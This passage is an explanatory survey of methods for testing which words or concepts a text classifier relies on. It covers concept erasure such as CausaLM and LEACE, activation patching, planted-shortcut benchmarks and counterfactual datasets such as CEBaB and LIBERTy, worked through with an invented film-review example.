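If a tool's documentation doesn't say how it fills the gaps, we can find out by testing the tool on a classifier whose formula we know. The classifier, like M1, should give one of two correlated words a coefficient of zero, and the test text should contain both words. If the unused word gets a score clearly different from zero, the tool is giving it credit for its correlation with the other word, and we can't tell from its highlights which of the two words another classifier uses.

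## Can the two influences be separated inside the model?

BERT and most other current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for each word in the text and updates these states in a series of layers. In each layer, units called attention heads copy information from the states of some words to the states of others. If a review contains both "Spielberg" and "superb", part of the influence of "Spielberg" on the output may therefore travel through the state of "superb".

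If we replace "Spielberg" and leave the rest of the review alone, the model's state at the position of "superb" may change, but the word there is still "superb". Any change in the output is therefore due to direct reliance on the name, whichever route the name's influence takes through the network. When that route passes through the state at "superb", it is easy to mistake the influence for an indirect effect.

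This also means that the state at one word's position inside the network can depend on other words. Suppose a network computes M2 by copying the name's value to the position of "superb" and reading the output from there. If we set the state at that position to zero in a review with both words, the output falls from 0.8 to 0.2, as if the network relied on "superb", which M2 ignores. If a network computes M3 by adding both words' values at that position, its output also falls by 0.6, which is twice its direct reliance on "superb".

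*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) shows that a word's influence can reach the end of the prompt. The experimenters gave Gemma-2-27B, a language model from Google, puzzles such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the answer is Ottawa, the capital of Oshawa's country. They then replaced the output of two attention heads at the end of the prompt with the same heads' output for a different puzzle, which included a university in another country and had a calling code as its answer. Before the replacement, the other country's capital usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands among the model's candidate answers. Afterward, it was in the top ten at least 73% of the time and in first place more than 40% of the time, although no word of the prompt had changed.

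To isolate one word's contribution, we would have to intervene before the first layer mixes information from different words, which amounts to editing the word itself. Interventions deeper in the network are more useful for studying concepts that many words express and for finding the route an influence takes.

### Making BERT forget a concept

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) starts with a commentary on CNN's website that calls Donald Trump "petty", "angry" and "vindictive". If a classifier labels the article negative, it could be responding to these adjectives or to Trump. Deleting his name wouldn't show which, because the rest of the article probably still reveals who it is about. Rewriting the article to be about another politician, with everything else unchanged, seemed too hard for the language models of the time. *CausaLM* therefore changes BERT's representation of the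 text rather than the text itself.

The method starts with a causal graph in which the politician and the adjectives both shape the text. A dashed line between them represents a possible common cause or a possible influence of one on the other. To measure the effect of the adjectives, we need a version of BERT whose states no longer reflect them but still reflect the politician. The adjectives are called the *treated concept* and the politician is called the *control concept*.

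To create this version, Feder and colleagues continue BERT's original training, in which it fills in masked words and judges whether one sentence follows another, and add two tasks. The quantity that BERT's training minimizes is

L = L_masked words + L_next sentence + L_control − λ L_treated.

Each L is the error on one task. A small classifier attached to BERT is trained to detect the treated concept. Because that term has a minus sign, BERT itself is trained to increase this classifier's errors, and λ sets how strongly. The control term has a plus sign, so BERT has to keep the information about the control concept.

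They then train the sentiment classifier twice, once on the ordinary BERT and once on the altered one. The estimated effect, called TReATE (textual representation-based average treatment effect), is the average over test texts of

Σ_labels |probability with ordinary BERT − probability with altered BERT|.

To check the estimates, they built datasets with edited versions of each text. For reviews, they deleted every adjective, so "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". For gender and race, they generated 33,738 sentences about people's moods from 42 templates and swapped the names and pronouns, so "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" became a sentence about Dan or about Nia. Each dataset had three versions, with progressively stronger correlation between the treated concept and the label. The control task was to identify the other parts of speech for adjectives, to predict race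 for gender, and to predict gender for race.

The table compares TReATE with the true effect, which is the change in the ordinary classifier's output after the edit. "Existing texts" is the difference in mean output between texts with and without the concept. INLP (iterative null-space projection) trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction that classifier uses from BERT's states, and repeats this until no linear classifier can detect the concept. INLP has no control concept.

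| Concept, correlation with label | True effect | TReATE | Existing texts | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, low | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 | – |
| Adjectives, medium | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| Adjectives, high | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender, low | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| Gender, medium | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender, high | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, low | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.591 |
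| Race, medium | 0.027 | 0.04 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race, high | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 | 0.650 |

TReATE is within 0.04 of the true effect in every row, though for race at the lowest correlation it is three times too high. The comparison of existing texts does much worse, but partly for a reason unrelated to correlated concepts. Deleting "lovely" lowers the output and deleting "terrible" raises it. Both changes count as positive amounts in the true effect, but they can cancel out in the comparison of existing texts, which is a difference between two means.

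### How much does the control concept help?

INLP overestimates the effect in all six tests, and for race at the lowest correlation its estimate is about 42 times the true effect. Feder and colleagues suggest this may be because INLP doesn't protect the control concept. That is plausible, but INLP also differs from CausaLM in how it removes the treated concept, so the comparison can't show how much of the error comes from leaving the control concept unprotected.

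A better test would be to run CausaLM itself with different controls. Feder and colleagues did this for the topics of film reviews, where adding a second control topic changed the estimates from 0.207 to 0.190, from 0.260 to 0.247 and from 0.605 to 0.607. They had no edited texts for topics, so nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth. When they tested what information remained in the altered BERT, new classifiers could detect gender and adjectives only slightly better than chance, while accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points.

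The close match between TReATE and the true effects is also somewhat surprising. The altered BERT has no information about gender, whereas the true effect comes from swapping one gender for the other, a mismatch Feder and colleagues acknowledge. In a simple additive model, removing the information would move the output only half as far as swapping it. Yet TReATE is higher than the true effect in five of the six tests on gender and race, possibly because two separately trained classifiers differ a little on every text and the estimator adds up absolute values, so these differences can't cancel out.

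Training a second classifier can also hide how much the original relies on a word. Suppose the original classifier is M2, and we make BERT forget "Spielberg" but keep "superb". The new classifier may learn to use the adjective instead, which would make it the same as M1. Its predictions would then differ from M2's only on the mismatch cases, so the probability of "positive" would change by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 on average, even though M2's direct reliance on the name is 0.6. The published tests provide little evidence about this risk, because their three versions vary the correlation between a concept and the label, not between two concepts.

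If one concept leads to the other, CausaLM's estimate includes an indirect effect as well as direct reliance. Feder and colleagues imagine a doctor's note in which a patient's depression leads to a treatment recommendation. Removing information about the depression from BERT also removes some information about the recommendation, so the estimate includes the depression's effect through the recommendation. The same would be true if naming Spielberg led reviewers to write "superb".

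### Why erasing one word changes the other

*Linear concept erasure* removes a concept from a network's states without training the network further. It aims for *linear guardedness*, where no linear predictor of the concept can do better than one that ignores the states. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) explain in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that this holds exactly when every number in the altered state has zero covariance with the concept.

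Many alterations achieve this. The best-known method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), chooses the one that changes the states least on average. It rescales the states so that their numbers are uncorrelated and equally variable, removes the part that correlates with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. For a concept that is either present or absent, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, this removes at most one direction. If we know for each text whether the concept z is present, Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give a simpler formula for the altered state x′:

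x′ = x − [Cov(x, z)/Var(z)] × (z − E[z]).

In other words, we subtract whatever a linear regression on the concept would predict.

Now suppose that a network's state consists of just two numbers, A for "Spielberg" and B for "superb", and we want to erase the name. In the invented collection, the variance of A is 0.25 and its covariance with B is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The formula replaces A with its average, 0.5. It also replaces B with B − 0.6(A − 0.5), because 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. (LEACE's general formula gives the same result here.) M1's output then changes even though it never uses the name:

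| Review contains | Share of reviews | B before | B after | M1 before | M1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both words | 40% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| neither word | 40% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| only "Spielberg" | 10% | 0 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| only "superb" | 10% | 1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

Each output moves by 0.18, compared with 0.3 for M2 and 0.24 for M3. These shifts are exactly half the differences in mean output between existing reviews with and without the name, which were 0.36, 0.6 and 0.48. Erasure has therefore brought back the omitted-variable bias we would get from comparing existing texts.

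If we replaced A with its average and left B alone, the outputs of M1, M2 and M3 would move by 0, 0.3 and 0.15, in proportion to their direct reliance on the name. This would not count as erasure, which is meant to make the name unpredictable, because we could still use B to guess correctly in 80% of reviews whether the name was there. Erasure requires altering everything correlated with the name, while testing reliance only requires removing the name's own contribution. The difference between erasing the name and removing only its own contribution is much like the difference between conditional and marginal Shapley values.

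The altered states may still contain the name in another form. In the table, B is 0.7 or −0.3 after erasure if the review names Spielberg, and 0.3 or 1.3 if it doesn't. A rule that recognizes these four values can tell every time whether the review names Spielberg, although no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that nonlinear predictors can recover concepts from real language models' states after linear erasure. If later layers of the network also recover a concept, a classifier may still use it after we think we have removed it.

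Holstege and colleagues try to limit the damage that removing one concept does to correlated concepts. In their example of a program that screens CVs, removing gender can harm the prediction of a person's profession because many professions are associated with one gender. Their method, SPLICE, also requires the covariance between the states and the task's label to stay the same.

This protects the task on average but doesn't isolate the name. Suppose people label the invented reviews according to M1's probabilities. After SPLICE erases the name, M1 returns about 0.69 for reviews with both words, which is closer to the original 0.8 than LEACE's 0.62. But it returns −0.25 for reviews with only "Spielberg" and 1.25 for reviews with only "superb", and its average change is still 0.18. Holstege and colleagues also prove that if we retrain a linear classifier on the altered states without penalizing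 large coefficients, SPLICE and LEACE give identical predictions. The choice between them therefore matters mostly when we leave the classifier unchanged, as we do when we want to explain it.

### When the erased direction belongs to another concept

In the calculation, we knew which number stood for the name. In a real network, researchers usually look for a concept's direction by training a linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish texts or images with the concept from those without it. If the probe is accurate, they assume it has found the concept.

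Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this assumption on ResNet50, a network that classifies images. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as dogs and buildings, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images that contained the object and 50 that didn't. They then trained a second probe to detect the same object, using as positive examples images that the first probe had wrongly flagged as containing it. None of the second probe's training images contained the object, yet its average accuracy was 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

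The two probes also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44 with each other. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a large part of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that tend to accompany the object.

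The experiment used images and small training sets, so the numbers may differ for text. But the same mistake could easily happen with the two words. If a network computed M1 and discarded the name in its first layer, leaving only B, a probe for "Spielberg" would still be 80% accurate, because it would detect "superb". Removing the probe's direction would then make M1's output constant, and we would wrongly conclude that the output depended entirely on the name. One safeguard is to test the probe on mismatch cases, because this probe would get all of them wrong.

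### Following one word's influence through the network

Unlike erasure, which tries to remove a concept from every text at once, *activation patching* copies the state of one component from one run of the network to another. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin in Pearl's drug example. They gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "The nurse said that", and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word.

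Suppose we replace "nurse" with "man" but keep one neuron at the value it had for "nurse". The change in the output is the effect that bypasses the neuron, which researchers call the direct effect. If we instead keep "nurse" and give only the neuron the value it has for "man", the change is the effect that goes through the neuron, called the indirect effect. Both are part of the model's direct reliance on the word "nurse", because no other word in the prompt has changed. According to the survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023), experiments of this kind found that the effects of gender bias were concentrated in a small part of the network.

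There are two ways to measure the effect through a component, and they can disagree. Let Y(t, c) be the output when the network reads text t but the component has the value it would have for text c. We write 1 for the original text and 0 for the version with one word replaced:

- *Noising* starts from the original text and gives the component its value for the edited one. The effect is Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0).
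- *Denoising* starts from the edited text and gives the component its value for the original. The effect is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0).

The noising effect minus the denoising effect is Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0). This is the interaction term from the two-by-two design, with the component and everything that bypasses it in place of the two words. In Pearl's terms, denoising gives the natural indirect effect, while noising gives the total effect minus the natural direct effect.

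Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that something always bypasses the component in a transformer. Each layer adds its results to a running total instead of replacing it, so information from earlier layers can get past any component. They prove that the size of the interaction is at most

(change in the component) × (change in what bypasses it) × (greatest curvature of the rest of the network).

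If the later layers only add up what they receive, the curvature is zero and the two measurements agree. The bound is also tighter for smaller edits. In tests on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996) when the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On a task where the names in the edited prompt were unrelated to the original ones, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

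Vig and colleagues assumed that there was no interaction because the two measurements were nearly equal in their data. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this near-equality to the small edits, which changed a single pronoun. However, in their own tests on a gender-bias task, the correlation was only 0.603, so even a short edit doesn't guarantee that the two measurements will agree. For two correlated words, these results are a further reason to substitute one word instead of rewriting the sentence, and to patch in both directions.

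### When another component takes over

The best-known case of interaction comes from a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Some of its attention heads, the *name movers*, copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Others, the *backup name movers*, do little until someone disables the name movers, and then do the same job. Disabling more components can therefore have a smaller effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads lowered the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads known to take part in the task lowered it by about 4.7.

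*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy based on a variant of the story of Suzy and Billy. This time Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so the shattering doesn't seem to depend on her throw. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. In a network, this means patching one component while holding later components, called *witnesses*, at their values from the original run.

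Without pinning, patching the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 and patching the name movers had an effect of only 0.14, which made it look as if the backups contributed more. With pinning, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

Pinning can also distinguish two networks that both compute M4. A *parallel* network has one head that detects "Spielberg" and another that detects "superb", and either is enough. In a *sequential* network, the head for "superb" responds only if the head for "Spielberg" has found nothing. Patching each head with its value for a review without its word lowers the output by these amounts in a review with both words:

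| Intervention | Parallel network | Sequential network |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the name head | 0 | 0 |
| Patch the adjective head | 0 | 0 |
| Patch the name head and pin the adjective head | 0 | 0.6 |
| Patch both heads | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the sequential network, pinning shows that the name produced the output and that "superb" was only a backup. In the parallel network, both heads are active, so pinning one doesn't help, and we find their joint effect only by patching them together. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore averages over many sets of patched and pinned components. A large model has too many sets to test them all, so the paper's method, JuntaLearner, learns which ones are worth testing. It starts with large sets, which can contain a component together with its backup, and gradually shrinks them.

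So far the practical gains are modest. *Slaying the Hydra* tested JuntaLearner on fifteen combinations of models and tasks and measured how much patching the highest-ranked heads reduced a model's performance. On a scale where 1 is the reduction from patching every head, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 with one setting per model and 0.67 with the best setting for each task, while patching heads one at a time scored 0.64. On the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner took about 15 minutes instead of 97.

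Pinning every available witness lowered all the scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, pinning helped find heads that mattered for one task and not for others, but patching those heads then reduced the model's performance less. The name movers may therefore be an unusually favourable case for pinning. Researchers also already knew the roles of those heads, whereas for the two words in a review, we would first have to find the heads that respond to each word by replacing one word at a time and seeing which heads change.

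## How often do explanations name the right cause when it is known?

Researchers could test pinning on the name movers because they already knew what those heads do. Nobody knows in advance which words an ordinary text classifier depends on, so there is usually no known answer to check an explanation against. Researchers have created known answers either by planting a word in the training data so that an accurate classifier has to use it, or by producing a second version of each text with one concept changed and measuring how the classifier's output changes.

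*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows why such tests are needed. It compares four common attribution methods on a BERT classifier's output for a sentence containing the name "eastwood". One method gave the name the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and one put it in the middle. Someone checking whether the classifier judges films by the people in them would not know which score to believe.

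### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues started from SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of its own texts, inserted made-up words into the copies, and let those words determine the label whatever the rest of the text said. They used three rules:

- *Single word*: one made-up word means label 0 and another means label 1.
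- *Word in context*: the same words determine the label, but only if a further made-up word is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: both words are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the last two rules, they also added single made-up words to ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one word alone was uninformative about the label.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, every classifier was at least 99.7% accurate. Networks trained on the original data were 50% accurate on these texts, so nothing else in them predicted the label.

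The table gives each method's precision, which is the share of its one or two top-ranked words that were planted. Each range covers all three datasets. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word. The gradient for a word is a list of numbers. A method can condense this list into one score by taking its mean or its length as a vector, or by multiplying it by the word's representation.

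| Method | LSTM, single word | LSTM, two-word rules | BERT, single word | BERT, two-word rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word or mask reference | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
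| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

The length of the gradient identified the words in the rule very well for BERT but poorly for the LSTM. A precision of about 0.5 on a two-word rule can mean a method finds one word and misses the other. On the toxicity data, for example, a reader ranking words by the LSTM's gradient scores would have had to go down to about the 26th word, on average, to find both words of the context rule. Taking the mean of BERT's gradient instead of its length cut the precision by more than half. Each figure comes from a single training run, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

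### Is the unused word correlated with the used one?

The classifier needs both words in these two-word rules, so the tests can't show whether a method would assign importance to a word like "Spielberg" in M1, which appears with the word the classifier uses but doesn't itself affect the output.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, come closer. Before planting a feature, they weaken the link between the original text and its label by keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. A classifier that ignores the planted feature then has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5 the original text doesn't help predict the label, so an accurate classifier must depend on the planted feature.

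In one experiment, researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so the articles were the only evidence for the label. The classifier was over 97% accurate. It used attention weights, which are often read as importance scores, to combine the states of the words. Articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Over eleven training runs, they received an average of 10.3% of the attention.

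In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues split each review in half. They matched the articles in one half to the label and replaced each article in the other half with one chosen at random, so only the first half's articles helped predict the label. In some training runs, the useless articles received a disproportionate share of attention. The researchers also tested *rationale models*, which select a few words and classify the text from those words alone. These models selected almost only articles, but one version often picked useless articles and missed predictive ones.

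This design has one feature that the classifier uses and one that it doesn't, but the articles in one half don't predict those in the other. It can detect a method that confuses similar words, but not one that credits an unused feature because it is correlated with a used one.

Zhou and colleagues examined correlated features in photographs of birds. When r is above 0.5, both the bird and a planted artifact, such as a watermark, help predict the label. The researchers acknowledge that there is then no standard answer to how much credit each should get, so they use Shapley values calculated from the classifier's accuracy. These values imply that the artifact's share should be at least 1.5 − r for a perfect classifier. At r = 0.8, any share from 70% to 100% would count as correct.

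Overlooking this problem can invalidate a benchmark. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced image datasets in which the relative importance of features was supposed to be known in advance. Zhou and colleagues object that a classifier trained to recognize backgrounds may ignore a foreground object even if the object is correlated with the label. They also retrained a model on another benchmark's pictures of dogs and birds, where the background always matched the animal. The model could classify the pictures from the animal alone, the background alone or both. It behaved like M4, so counting only the background as correct, as the benchmark did, was wrong.

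Neither the experiment with articles nor the one with made-up words tests a correlated pair in which only one word determines the label, but we could use the same approach to do so. Suppose we plant two made-up words in randomly labelled texts, in the same proportions as in the invented reviews, and let only the second word determine the label. A classifier that used the first word instead would be right 80% of the time but wrong on every mismatch case. High accuracy on the mismatch cases would therefore show that a classifier's decisions depend on the second word. We could then add and remove the first word to check that it doesn't affect the predicted probabilities either.

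The precision of the top-ranked word can be perfect even when an explanation gives credit to a word the classifier doesn't use. If the classifier returns 1 when the second word is present and 0 otherwise, the conditional Shapley values for a text with both words are 0.35 for the second word and 0.15 for the first, which the classifier ignores. To detect this error, we would also need a measure that compares the unused word's value with zero.

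### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Real classifiers rarely depend on made-up words. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) instead used real reviews from OpenTable, a restaurant booking website, and paid people to change one aspect of each (food, service, ambiance or noise). In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes a review of terrible lobster with the same decor and waiter, and its overall rating falls from four stars to two. The project expanded 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts, each rated by five people.

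The reference effect is the classifier's output for the edited review minus its output for the original. An explanation method must predict this difference without seeing the edited review, and its error is the distance between its prediction and the reference. The editors kept everything else the same, so the reference is close to a direct effect. In CEBaB's causal graph, no aspect affects another, so the total effect should be about the same as the direct effect.

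Abraham and colleagues compared established methods, including CausaLM and INLP, with a simple form of matching. To estimate how editing a review would change the classifier's output, matching finds another real review with the aspect ratings the edited review should have, then subtracts the classifier's output for the original review from its output for the matched one. Most of the established methods did not outperform matching.

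In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had a language model edit reviews, telling it which concept to change and which common causes to keep fixed. These edits gave the best explanations on CEBaB. The researchers also trained an encoder to find existing reviews that resembled such edits. The encoder outperformed the other matching methods, and matching was up to 1,000 times faster than generating new text. Averaging over several edits or matches improved every method.

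Gat and colleagues also proposed a minimum standard called *order-faithfulness*. If an explanation ranks one change above another, the first change should have the larger effect. They prove that explanations from approximate counterfactual texts always meet this standard, while for any method that uses only existing texts, an unobserved common cause can reverse the true order without changing the explanation. The first result relies on the average output for the approximate texts being equal to the average under a real intervention. A language model's edits may not satisfy that equality, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular model will produce faithful explanations.

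To measure a direct effect, Gat and colleagues advise telling the language model to keep mediators fixed as well. This instruction is important when concepts influence each other.

### LIBERTy: effects from a known writing process

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replace the human editors with a writing process whose rules they chose. A causal graph specifies which concepts influence which, and an equation with a random term sets each concept's value. GPT-4o then writes a text from these values, a template and a *persona* (a few facts about the imaginary author). It always picks the most likely next word, so that random word choice doesn't add further differences.

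To produce the counterfactual text, they keep the random terms, template and persona, change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. The three datasets are:

- *Workplace violence*: interviews with nurses, from which a classifier predicts whether they will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence. Concepts such as gender, race, age, seniority and department influence the label.
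- *Disease detection*: posts describing symptoms. The disease is the label, and it causes the symptoms.
- *CV screening*: personal statements by job applicants, labelled by the applicant's quality.

In the CV dataset, gender influences only education directly. With a numerical code for each concept, two of the equations are:

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + random term

quality = 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + random term

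The results are rounded to the nearest permitted level. Education also influences experience, certificates, volunteering and socioeconomic status. These rules are loosely inspired by American labour statistics, and Toker and colleagues don't present them as facts about real applicants.

One example is a Hispanic woman aged 33 to 44 with a bachelor's degree, 6 to 10 years of experience and no certificates, whose label is "potential hire". For one plausible set of random terms, changing her gender to male produces a counterfactual statement in which the applicant also has a master's degree, 11 to 25 years of experience and certificates, and the label becomes "recommended".

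### How the methods scored

Toker and colleagues explained five classifiers. They trained three on the generated texts (DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen 2.5 model) and gave two language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, only instructions. They tested eight explanation methods, seven of which can explain individual outputs:

| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
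|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of all concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, encoder without further training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual texts written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease dataset and trained classifiers only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

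Error distance averages three measures of how far the predicted change in the label probabilities is from the reference. Order-faithfulness is the share of cases in which the method correctly orders the effects of two changes to the same text, counted separately for each label. The best method therefore got the order right about three times in four.

The matching method's lead depends on the classifier. The matching encoder and one of the five classifiers are both DeBERTa models trained to predict the label. For that classifier, the error was 0.16 and order-faithfulness was 0.88, compared with 0.48 and 0.70 for GPT-4o. For Llama 3.1, the sentence encoder had almost the same average error as the trained one. The method's success is also a little puzzling, because an encoder trained on the label should place texts with the same label close together. One might therefore expect the nearest match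 to show too little change. Toker and colleagues suggest only that training for the task produces more meaningful matches.

A ranking of concepts over a whole dataset is often what an auditor wants. Toker and colleagues publish the top of this ranking for three combinations of classifier and dataset:

| Classifier and dataset | Largest reference effect | Matching with the trained encoder | Texts written by Gemini |
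|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, violence | gender | gender | gender |
| DeBERTa, disease | light sensitivity | light sensitivity | weakness |
| GPT-4o, CVs | work experience | education | education |

The mistake in the last row is small, because the reference effects of work experience and education on GPT-4o were 0.73 and 0.68. ConceptSHAP, the eighth method, calculates Shapley values for concepts inside the network. On average, it put concepts in the right order less than half the time in each dataset.

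### Why did the rewritten texts do so badly?

Gemini's rewritten texts had an order-faithfulness of 0.49, although Gat and colleagues had found such texts to be the best explanations on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the reference counterfactuals were made. In CEBaB, people made small edits to short reviews, which a language model can imitate well. LIBERTy's counterfactuals come from a causal model that Gemini was never shown. Matching draws its comparison texts from the same writing process as the reference.

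Part of the problem is that LIBERTy's reference is a total effect, because it recalculates everything that depends on the changed concept, including mediators. Suppose that naming Spielberg leads reviewers to write "superb". A method that correctly reports M1's direct reliance on the name as 0 would miss the average reference effect by 0.36, while a simple comparison of existing reviews would give 0.36 and match the reference exactly. For M3, the two words have equal direct effects of 0.3, but the total effects are 0.48 for the name and 0.3 for the adjective. A method that correctly measures direct reliance would therefore report a tie and fail to match the reference order.

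However, this can't explain the whole gap. The two methods that match on concepts also approximate direct effects, because they look for texts in which all the other concepts are the same, yet they scored much better than Gemini's texts. Gemini also did worst on the disease dataset, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. Only two of the seven symptoms in that dataset, light sensitivity and nasal congestion, influence another symptom (headache). The other five have no mediators, so their direct and total effects should be the same.

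Toker and colleagues also tried four sets of instructions for Gemini, using the CV dataset and the three trained classifiers:

| Instruction | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Change only this concept | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Some of the listed concepts may need to change too | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Keep the common causes fixed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Keep the common causes fixed and let mediators change | 0.57 | 0.54 |

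They call the last version the best and used it in the main experiments, but the second did better on both averages. They label the second version "Fix All", although its published instruction allows linked changes and doesn't require Gemini to keep anything fixed. The instruction to change nothing else, which is closest to a test of direct reliance, did worst, as we would expect if the reference measures total effects. Even so, the errors of all four versions are much closer to each other than to the best matching method's error of 0.35 on this dataset.

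The wording of the reference texts is another source of error. In one published pair, an applicant's socioeconomic background changes from low to medium, but GPT-4o also added claims that she has led teams and raised client engagement. A classifier that judges applicants could easily respond to those claims. Toker and colleagues count GPT-4o as part of the writing process, so the new statement is still a valid counterfactual by their definition. However, the added claims are a side edit for anyone who wants to know how the classifier responds to socioeconomic background.

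The extra changes in the reference texts would penalize careful edits. If Gemini alters two concepts that the classifier ignores, the output stays the same both times, so the two concepts tie in the explanation. The reference texts probably move the output by different small amounts, so the tie counts as a mistake. This may be why Gemini's order-faithfulness was only 0.10 for Llama 3.1 on the disease dataset. Random guesses without ties would score about 0.5.

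People who checked the generated texts gave the counterfactual pairs an average plausibility score of 4.44 out of 5 and could find or infer 94.2% of the intended concept values. For the CV dataset, they could find or infer only 84.7%, so some of that dataset's reference effects may reflect intended changes that do not appear in the text.

### Does GPT-4o use race and gender?

The same pairs of texts show how sensitive each classifier is to a concept. For each pair, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the three label probabilities, which gives a score between 0 and 2. The last row gives the concept's effect on the label under the dataset's own equations:

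| Classifier | Violence: race | Violence: gender | Violence: age | Violence: department | CVs: race | CVs: gender | CVs: age | CVs: education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.350 | 1.192 | 0.758 | 0.595 | 0.715 | 0.432 | 0.613 | 1.297 |
| T5 | 0.421 | 0.743 | 0.512 | 0.569 | 0.742 | 0.398 | 0.513 | 1.143 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.691 | 1.314 | 1.045 | 1.308 | 0.522 | 0.361 | 0.503 | 0.799 |
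| Llama 3.1 | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.397 | 0.437 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.594 | 0.300 | 1.203 | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.355 | 0.679 |
| Effect on the label | 0.484 | 1.271 | 1.154 | 1.232 | 0.636 | 0.369 | 0.913 | 1.357 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o are less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to be. The table supports this only weakly. Llama 3.1's scores on the violence dataset are almost the same for department as for race, gender and age, so its low sensitivity isn't specific to demographic concepts. GPT-4o has the highest score for race of the five classifiers on that dataset, and that score exceeds race's effect on the label.

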